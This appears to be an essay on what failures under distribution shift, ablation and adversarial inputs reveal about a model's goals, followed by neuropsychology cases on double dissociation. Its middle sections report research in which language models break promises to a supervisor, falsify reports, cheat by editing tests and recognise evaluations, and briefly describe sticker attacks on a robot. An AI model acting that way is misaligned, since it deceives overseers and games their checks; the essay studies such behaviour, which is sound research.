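# What a model's failures on unfamiliar inputs, under ablation and under attack show about its goals and mechanisms

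## The inference from a failure to a goal or a mechanism

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training. During training, the network runs on many examples while an algorithm gradually changes its many adjustable values, called parameters, to improve a score. The trained network, or model, may recognise images, write text or steer a robot. Nobody wrote the procedure it follows, and it has too many parameters for anyone to read the procedure off them directly. Researchers therefore often study a model's failures to learn what goals it has or how it works inside. They put it in situations that training never covered, switch off parts of it, or give it inputs chosen to make it fail, and reason back from what goes wrong. Neuroscientists similarly infer the function of a brain area from the effects of damage to it.

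Inferring a goal or a mechanism from a failure is risky because the researcher observes only the failure, and usually more than one goal or mechanism could explain it.

### What training leaves open

In a hypothetical example, engineers train a robot arm to put cups on a shelf. A neural network controls the arm using camera images, and each cup that ends up on the shelf earns a point. The shelf is blue and on the left in every training session. After enough training, the robot rarely misses.

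At least four procedures would give it this record. It might look for the shelf, look for something blue, carry every cup to the left and let go at shelf height, or run through one stored arm movement whatever the camera shows. All four earn the same points, so training on the score does not favour the one the engineers intended. Which one emerges depends on other factors, such as how easily the training algorithm finds it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same task in those mazes, but they differ in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

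The general term for this is underspecification, from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data from the training domain. The paper's experiments show that these models can behave very differently outside that domain, although developers often treat them as interchangeable.

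Two models can behave identically and still differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with loops among its units and one a simple chain, built so that their outputs at a fixed delay match exactly for every input. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't distinguish the networks, however many are run, but recording from a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Networks can also differ in this way without being built to. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a string of binary digits has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the running answer, by replacing a group's activity with its activity on another input and checking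 whether the output changed accordingly. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

Two networks can be equally accurate and still behave slightly differently. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories went through the same final training phase of 10,000 updates and ended with average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%. Their internal representations remained measurably different, and they gave different answers on 2.7% of the examples.

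The ambiguity matters more with language models. Developers train many of them with a grader, an automated process that scores each output. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will act identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed the grader rewards. They took a late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, and trained two copies on invented documents, one on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other on documents saying that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first broke it 87% of the time and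 the second 9%. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Even "it seeks reward" may be too coarse a description. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes a model that wants reward for its own sake, a model that does what training rewards in order to gain power later, and a model with a collection of habits that happened to score well. All three would act alike in training but could behave very differently afterwards.

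### Three kinds of breakdown

Call a failure outside a model's ordinary working conditions a breakdown. The cup robot can suffer one in three ways.

Suppose the engineers move the shelf to the right, but the robot carries the cup to the left as before and drops it on the floor. Moving the shelf created a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the model now meets. Real robot models fail in much the same way. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered a standard set of simulated tasks on which such models succeed more than 90% of the time. When the researchers moved the target object, the arm reached for the object's old position, and when they removed it, the gripper closed on air. The arm also made nearly the same movement as before when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

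A researcher might instead ablate part of the network, which means switching it off or replacing it to see what changes. The counterpart in a brain is a lesion. Suppose that after one ablation the robot still grips cups but sets them down anywhere.

Describing which part the researcher disabled requires some terms for the parts of a model. The smallest unit is the neuron, which adds up weighted numbers from other neurons and passes on a result, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before. Language models and many robot models also contain attention heads, which let the model use information from other words or image patches when it processes one of them. The activations of all the neurons in a layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, called activation space. A concept such as "shelf" often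 corresponds to a direction in that space, which is a particular mix of many neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

The size of an ablation's effect does not establish what the removed part was for. Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a single neuron often helps to encode several unrelated features, so removing it disturbs all of them. Researchers have also switched off many attention heads in language models with little visible effect.

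Finally, someone might stick a label reading "shelf" on the rubbish bin, causing the robot to drop the cup into the bin. The label is an adversarial input, one that somebody has found or designed to make the model fail. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested printed stickers on a simulated household robot. Iranmanesh and Liu first fitted the robot with an image-and-text model that was vulnerable to this attack, because its original object detector was not. The attack worked in 67.8% of the 59 episodes in which they could rule out the robot's existing limitations as the cause, and in some of these the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. The error is known to come from how the robot reads the scene, and nothing in the result suggests that the robot had stopped trying to fetch the right object.

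### Four things a breakdown might reveal

When people say that a failure "shows what the model is really doing", they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. For the cup robot, it is the number of cups on the shelf, which the engineers know because they wrote the scoring rule. The cup on the floor is no reason to doubt this. If the rule had instead awarded points for cups at certain coordinates, the robot could have dropped the same cup in the same place, and the rule would have been at fault. The engineers have to read the training code to tell these cases apart. Hubinger and colleagues stress the difference between what something was optimized to do and what it optimizes for, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap, which was designed to keep water in but doesn't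 optimize for anything itself.

The behavioural objective is the goal that best predicts what the model does across situations. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working out from an agent's behaviour which reward the behaviour serves. Anything that behaves has a behavioural objective by this definition, including the bottle cap, though the bottle cap's objective only restates its behaviour. The concept is useful when a short description predicts a lot of behaviour. "Carries cups to the left" predicts what the robot does before and after the engineers move the shelf, while "puts cups on the shelf" predicts it only before the move. Moving the shelf does not rule out every other explanation, though. A stored arm movement would have dropped the cup in the same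 place, and to exclude it the engineers would have to start the cup somewhere new and see whether it still ends up on the left.

It is harder to decide how specifically to describe such a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. They also imagine the maze with no cheese in it, where wandering at random does as well as any search. By the same reasoning, removing the cup robot's shelf would be a poor test of whether it aims at shelves. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which seems stronger than their argument supports. We can still use an experiment to distinguish between two candidate goals that predict different movements, even if no experiment can identify a single correct description.

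Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that an agent may fail consistently because it cannot do the task, whatever its goal. The cup robot, for example, may never have learned to reach to the right. Scoring skill and choice separately addresses this problem. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) did this in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, with a simulated arm that had to pick a named object from among several. In training the arm met every object and every location, but not every pairing of the two. It ended near the named object in 100% of trials with familiar pairings and 2% with new ones, and grasped that object in 44% and 0%. It grasped any object at all in 57% of familiar trials and 31% of new ones. Most of the decline therefore came from the choice of object, but the arm also became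 considerably worse at grasping, so the wrong choice of target does not fully explain the failure.

A represented goal is a state inside the model that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes something similar, a model that consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. The cup robot might contain a state that stands for "cup on the left" and compare possible movements against it, or it might have no such state and just act out of habit. The difference would show in new conditions. If an obstacle were in the way, a robot with a represented goal should look for a way round it.

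Finding such a state requires looking inside the model, and finding information there is only the first step. Arghal and colleagues had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square, and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the model's position and the goal's location from its activations. The probes recovered a coarse map. Millière and Buckner compare this sort of result to reading the ripples after somebody throws block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment one could work out the word, but the pond does not represent it. The standard philosophical test they follow also requires that the state influence behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and that the model be able to get the matter wrong. Behaviour alone is a poor substitute for this evidence. In one version of the grid, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door to open. The model picked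 up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The model may have learned a goal of collecting keys, or the key may simply have distracted it.

Lastly, the mechanism is the series of internal steps by which the model turns inputs into outputs. Two robots with the same represented goal may find the shelf in different ways, one by its colour and the other by its edges. Changing a single input and checking whether anything later in the process changes is a better test of the mechanism than watching where the cup lands. *CaPtain* (2026) reports that robot models pointed to objects correctly after training on an early version of the data, in which each object's position varied by only about 1.4 centimetres between episodes. Swapping the camera image for another left the probabilities they gave to the coordinates unchanged, because the models were getting the positions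 from the name of the task and ignoring the image. Training data with wider layouts, with a spread of about 15 centimetres, and varied lighting, camera angles and materials produced models that did use the image.

### Where the views divide

Researchers disagree about how much a failure can show about these four targets. One view is that when a model stays skilful in a new situation but pursues the wrong thing (goal misgeneralization), its behaviour reveals the goal it learned. A second view, from the study of brain injury, is that selective damage reveals separate parts, especially when two cases of damage show opposite patterns of loss (a double dissociation). An objection to both views is that many designs could produce the same failure, so even a striking one may do little to favour any of them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that many failures express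 no goal at all, since a model that gets a task wrong will often get it wrong differently, or get it right, on the next attempt.

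## The view that a competent failure exposes the goal

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) pointed out that a bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface for traffic, and that we learn the properties of its materials only when it is overloaded. He thought something similar holds for anything that suits its surroundings, whether by design or by evolution. As long as such a system can meet the demands on it, we can predict its behaviour from its goal and its surroundings while knowing very little about its insides. Birds and aeroplanes, for example, both fly even though they are built differently. When the surroundings demand more than the system can deliver, its internal structure starts to "show through". For example, we learn what limits an electric motor's speed when a job calls for faster reversals than it can manage.

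Simon's examples concern limits on ability, but some AI researchers reason similarly about goals. Because good performance in training does not show which goal a model has learned, they change the situation so that the intended goal and the alternatives would lead to different actions, without making it harder to act well. If the model then skilfully does the wrong thing, the natural explanation is that it was pursuing a different goal all along.

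### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard example. The researchers trained neural networks to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of an automatically generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to random places that the player could reach. The agent (the trained network playing the game) still got through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

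An agent that dies or gets stuck has suffered a capability failure, because it has lost the skill. Langosco and colleagues contrasted this with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent skilfully pursues a proxy goal that matched the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. They argued that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains the idea with the moved coin.

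The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to move right, since the coin always lay beside that wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" is still a slightly too simple description, because the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have. This suggests that the coin still had some influence on its path.

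### Why it matters that the agent fails skilfully

If the agent had run into the first enemy and died, nobody could have inferred much about its goal. An agent seeking the coin would sometimes die there, and so would one heading for the end of the level or one pressing buttons at random.

The actual failure is much more informative. Because the levels vary, an agent is unlikely to reach the far end by luck or by replaying a memorised sequence. It has to time its moves to obstacles in layouts it has never seen, and those moves make sense together if it is heading to the right. Getting past the enemies also shows that the agent can see them and control its character, which rules out some other explanations for the failure. The engineers had no such evidence about the cup robot when they moved the shelf, since it might have been repeating one stored arm movement.

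Langosco and colleagues made this reasoning precise with a method that Orseau and colleagues had published in 2018 for telling agents from devices. A device, in this sense, follows a fixed rule for what to do in each state, while an agent acts so as to earn some reward. The researchers list the possible rules and the possible rewards and give each a prior probability. They then take the path that the model followed in the new situation and work out how probable it would be if the model were an agent:

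P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | reward R) × P(R)

The probability of the path for an agent is a sum over all the candidate rewards, and its probability for a device is the corresponding sum over the candidate rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the model earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate reward.

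They checked this on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. One policy (a rule for choosing actions) always went to the square where the goal had been during training. Its path was several million times more probable for an agent than for a device, and the method calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. Both policies fail at the intended task, but only the first gives an observer grounds for naming a goal.

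The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, and it requires someone to choose the prior probabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) keeps the central requirement but drops the priors. Under its definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal only if it is robustly capable of achieving some other goal in the new situations while doing very badly at the intended one.

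Skill alone does not show that the agent has a represented goal. "Reach the right-hand end" describes its behavioural objective whether or not any state inside the network represents the right-hand end. The agent would also have taken much the same path if it had wanted the coin but mistaken the end of the level for the coin's location.

### Proxies of other kinds

CoinRun could have been a peculiar case, so Langosco and colleagues built other environments. In one, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though location was by then an unreliable guide.

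In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line whose position varied, so no location could serve as a proxy. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. The agent misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but it did not fail at all if they wanted it to collect yellow things. Its training gave it no way to tell which they meant.

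The last game shows that a proxy need not match the intended goal perfectly in training. The agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on collecting keys did well. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the display of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

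In CoinRun, the researchers also found that parts of one system can learn different proxies. The agent was trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to those values. Yet when the wall was made permeable, the actor went straight through it and away from those positions. Anyone who had inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, and would have wrongly predicted its behavior. Moving the coin and making the wall permeable exposed what the actor pursues, so people who say that a failure exposes "the goal" need to specify which part of the system they mean.

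### Consistent choices between unfamiliar objects

One wrong destination is weak evidence for a goal. If an agent has goals that carry over to new situations, its choices there should be consistent with each other. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents. They trained each agent to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then trained most of them to find a different one. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They used 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of objects.

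To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, with a larger difference between scores predicting a stronger preference. They worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, where guessing would get about half right. An agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds generally preferred crosses to diamonds as well, although nothing in training had rewarded this kind of consistency.

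Some of the preferences came from the first stage of training. Agents still favoured features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new feature less. The order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences. A developer who knows only the most recent training objective may struggle to predict which way the agent will go.

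Brown and Young also predicted the preferences from the training history alone, using a simple model in which a few numbers change during training according to what would earn reward. The predictions were fairly accurate, including for kinds of training history not used to fit the model. This seems to me the best evidence in these small worlds that a learned goal is more than a label people attach to a failure afterwards, but it does not show that the same goals would appear in another setting. These agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour, whereas the agent that chose between the gem and the line went by colour.

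### Levels that tell the goals apart

If an agent has learned a proxy because training never separated it from the intended goal, then training that separates them should help. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the CoinRun training levels. Doing this in only 2% of the levels made the agent go for the coin far more often in the tests, and larger shares helped more.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a small share is enough. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the true one. A CoinRun level with the coin at the far right roughly fits this definition. A level is distinguishing, by an amount C, if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. A proxy-distinguishing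 distribution shift is a change from training, where a share α of the levels are distinguishing, to deployment, where a larger share β are. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

Ordinary training seeks the policy with the highest average score, but in practice it stops at one within some small ε of the best. If scores range from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. In deployment, such a policy can lose more than β × C on average. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, for example, a policy that was nearly optimal in training can lose more than 0.45. The theorem proves only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on which policies the training algorithm tends to find.

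Their alternative is to train against regret, the difference between the agent's score on a level and the best score anyone could get there. An adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to make its highest regret as low as possible, an objective called minimax regret. If a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε therefore scores, on average, within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment.

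Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both methods in three grid games modelled on the earlier ones. In two of the games, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1% were. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of regret-based training they tried generalized correctly at 1%. Training with the most flexible adversary, when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, succeeded in every game at every non-zero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

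Without that information, the method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. It had to estimate the best possible score from the best score the agent had achieved so far, and agents rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests. The adversary's regret estimates were therefore low on those levels, which were the ones that mattered.

These results fit the idea that the agents had learned proxy goals, but they do not prove it. Training with the coin moved would also help an agent whose goal had always been the coin but that failed to recognise it in a new place.

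### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The remedy also assumes that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels, which fails for a language model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards. The grader sets the reward, so training never penalises the model for this behaviour. More variety may even make the problem worse. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even when it starts out rare. Finding out what the grader rewards is a strategy that works in nearly every game, unlike "move right", which works in only one.

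Højmark and colleagues, whose experiment on two copies of OpenAI's o3 model came up earlier, dealt with this by changing the model's beliefs and keeping the task the same. For each belief, they trained the model on about 4,600 documents written by a language model, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief is true. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, because the trained model might simply imitate that behaviour. The researchers didn't state the beliefs in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might reject such strange beliefs or recognise a test.

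Teaching a model one new belief is not enough to identify its goal. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw such inferences in early trials. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

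Each copy of the model therefore learns two opposed preferences. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. If f is the use of comprehensions, the measure is:

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users do not − rate of f when users want f and the grader does not

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation in place of the users. They also repeated it for two other points of coding style.

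To test the new measure on cases where the answer was known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but it also means that a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence about an unfamiliar model.

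A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Redwood had rewarded any accepted solution, and both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise for Kimi agrees with Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less strongly than gpt-oss-120b. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to change how it builds lists.

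The researchers then examined four snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between two parties grew during training whenever one of them was the grader, and changed comparatively little otherwise. The growth varied across the sets, and on one that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

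The promise experiment applied the same method to honesty. The model needed a restricted tool to finish its task, and could get access only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The change of belief raised the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87% in the late snapshot, which multiplied the odds by roughly 70, and from 24% to 40% in the early one, which multiplied them by about two. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

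Competence matters here as it did in CoinRun. The late snapshot's 9% shows that it can keep the promise, so inability does not explain why the snapshot usually breaks the promise under the other belief. The two copies have learned different things about the grader and the leadership, and they behave accordingly.

The gap might also have grown between snapshots because later ones remembered the documents better, as they mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues checked this for the coding-style results by counting only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early snapshot's answers.

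In the promise experiment, both sets of documents also had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking on the early snapshot to well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general, regardless of who was supposed to value it. On the late snapshot, the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task left the rate close to where it had started. The documents therefore did not create the promise-breaking. The evidence for reward-seeking is the difference in rates between the two copies, since the rate in either copy alone is weak evidence.

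The result may not extend to other inputs or training runs. A model may try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a task resembles its training, so Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only for a particular range of inputs. They tested mostly short programming tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run.

The method also does not distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because both produce the same behavior while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that would fit training equally well.

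There is a little evidence from inside a model that might help narrow this down. Anthropic found that suppressing a representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, according to a passage from Anthropic's report that a reader quoted in the online discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work.

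The last difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. It was seeking reward, but its answer would count as evidence that it was not. Another model believed that a stated grader preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Training the beliefs into the model makes it less likely to recognise the test, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure that this will keep working on models that can detect changes to their beliefs. With such a model, a small gap could mean either that it is indifferent to the grader or that it has recognised the experiment.

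## The view that selective damage exposes separate parts

Researchers can learn about a model's goals by changing what it sees or believes, and about its inner workings by damaging it. After one ablation, the cup robot could still grip cups but set them down anywhere, which suggests that its network has one part for gripping and another for placing. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thought and behaviour, have long drawn similar conclusions from patients who lose one ability and keep another. They call these separate parts modules. A module makes a somewhat independent contribution to the whole system, and damage can affect it on its own. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), gives the example of a stereo system, where a broken speaker leaves the amplifier working.

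Separate modules are usually only one of several possible explanations for a patient's losses, so neuropsychologists have looked for patterns of loss that the other explanations explain poorly.

### Why one patient is not enough

Some patients lose two abilities together, which neuropsychologists call an association. Both abilities might depend on one module, or they might depend on separate modules that lie side by side in the brain or share a blood supply, so that almost any injury to one also damages the other. In the second case, the association reflects only the brain's anatomy, not how the mind works.

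A one-way dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability and keeps another, doesn't show that the two abilities depend on separate parts, because the lost ability may be the harder one. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so the pattern is no reason to think the brain has a separate module for them. The cup robot's ablation has the same weakness. Placing a cup on a shelf may take more precision than gripping it, in which case general damage to the network would impair placing first.

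Hans-Lukas Teuber raised this problem in a review published in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if the same damage spares touch, this doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because both senses might depend on them and sight might just be more fragile. He had a precedent in Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, wherever the damage was, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of it. Lashley concluded that a single area can work at different levels of complexity, and that damage may limit its complex functions while sparing the simple ones.

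Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient with the opposite loss. He called the combination a double dissociation:

- Patient A performs normally on task I and poorly on task II.
- Patient B, whose lesion is in a different place, performs normally on task II and poorly on task I.

If task I is telling things apart by touch and task II is telling them apart by sight, patient A, who can do only the first, might show only that the ability to do it by sight is easier to damage. That cannot also explain patient B, who can still tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

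Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", which is too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz, an early commentator, pointed out that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty, and called the argument pragmatic but no less valuable for that. Davies defends much the same position. He treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, as in the rest of science, in which a double dissociation shifts support towards whichever theory explains it best and a better explanation may always turn up.

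From the 1960s, researchers in the new field of cognitive neuropsychology used double dissociations to study the mind's components and paid less attention to where in the brain those components were. Like Teuber, they looked for two patients with opposite impairments, but they dropped his requirement that the lesions be in different places.

### HM and KF: two kinds of memory

Short-term memory holds a telephone number for the few seconds it takes to dial it, while long-term memory holds events and facts for minutes to a lifetime. In the 1960s, psychologists disagreed about whether these were two systems or one.

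Some of the best evidence came from HM, a man with severe epilepsy. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes to try to control the seizures. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that HM's IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after it. Yet half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten, or remember having eaten at all. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored zero on the hard pairs and did not improve with practice. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards.

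HM's case did not prove that short-term and long-term memory are independent systems. According to the leading theory of the time, information reached long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. Long-term memory therefore needed everything that short-term memory needed, plus something extra, and HM could have lost only the extra part. The theory did rule out the opposite case, in which a patient's short-term memory had failed but the patient could still learn new things.

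Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, described such a patient. KF had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He could repeat at most two digits, and often failed to do that. On the word-pair test that HM had failed, he scored 14.5, less than half a standard deviation below the average for healthy people in their twenties (mean 15.72, standard deviation 2.81). He learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, where healthy people took nine on average, and could still recall seven of the words two months later. When Elizabeth Warrington first told Shallice about KF, Shallice replied that such a case was theoretically impossible.

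KF might have had trouble hearing or saying the digits, so Warrington and Shallice tested both. They read out lists of numbers at one per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He tapped for all 20 targets and for only one of the 60 other numbers, so he was hearing them well enough. He did no better overall when he could point to the digits on a card instead of saying them.

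KF also had other impairments. His speech was halting, his verbal IQ was 79, and he spelled like a six-year-old. But these problems make his normal learning more impressive, because poor language should have made it harder for him to learn lists and pairs of words.

Together, the cases of HM and KF favoured theories in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store for speech. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) recounts that the standard theory had also treated the short-term store as a general workspace for thinking, but patients like KF managed everyday life far too well for that. Because such patients were rare, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch tried to reproduce the deficit in students by having them repeat strings of up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems. If reasoning used the same store, it should have broken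 down as the store filled up. At eight digits the students took about 50% longer, but their error rate stayed at around 5%. Baddeley and Hitch replaced the single store with what they called working memory, in which a system that controls attention uses one temporary store for speech and another for visual and spatial information.

A later patient, PV, showed that the short-term store for speech matters for some kinds of learning. Like KF, she had a very poor short-term memory for speech. She learned pairs of words in her native Italian at a normal rate, but when she tried to learn the Russian for eight Italian words, she had learned none by the time every healthy participant knew all eight. The store seems to help people learn the sound of unfamiliar words. Warrington and Shallice had tested KF's learning with familiar words and pictures, so they could have missed a similar problem. "Intact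 long-term memory" was therefore too broad a description of what these patients had kept, but the case for separate systems still holds.

### KT and WB: two ways to read a word

Many English words break the rules of spelling. "Mint" and "tint" are regular, "pint" is irregular, and "wint" is a non-word that any fluent reader can pronounce. Brain damage can affect these types of word differently. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) discusses two patients who show this. KT read 100% of regular words and non-words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

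The standard explanation is that readers have two routes from print to speech. On the lexical route, they recognise the whole word and retrieve its pronunciation from memory. On the other route, they convert letters to sounds by rule. Nobody has a stored pronunciation for "wint", so only the rules can produce one. The rules give the wrong pronunciation for "pint", so readers have to retrieve it from memory. Readers can use either route for regular words. KT's results fit damage to the lexical route, and WB's fit damage to the rules.

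The mistakes that patients like KT make support this explanation. *Surface dyslexia*, by Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues, describes two people with the same disorder who tended to read "broad" as "brode" and "steak" as "steek", the pronunciations that the rules would give. If they had just found irregular words difficult, they could have guessed at random or said nothing. The score of 47% shows how much KT had lost, but errors of this kind are better evidence of how such a reader still reads.

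Davies takes the reading errors of an earlier patient, GR, as evidence for a direct route from print to meaning, alongside the one through sound. GR, who had a missile injury to the left side of his brain, read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". The words in each pair are related in meaning, but "hangman" shares no sounds with "guilty". These errors had already undermined the view that readers must turn print into sound before they can reach its meaning.

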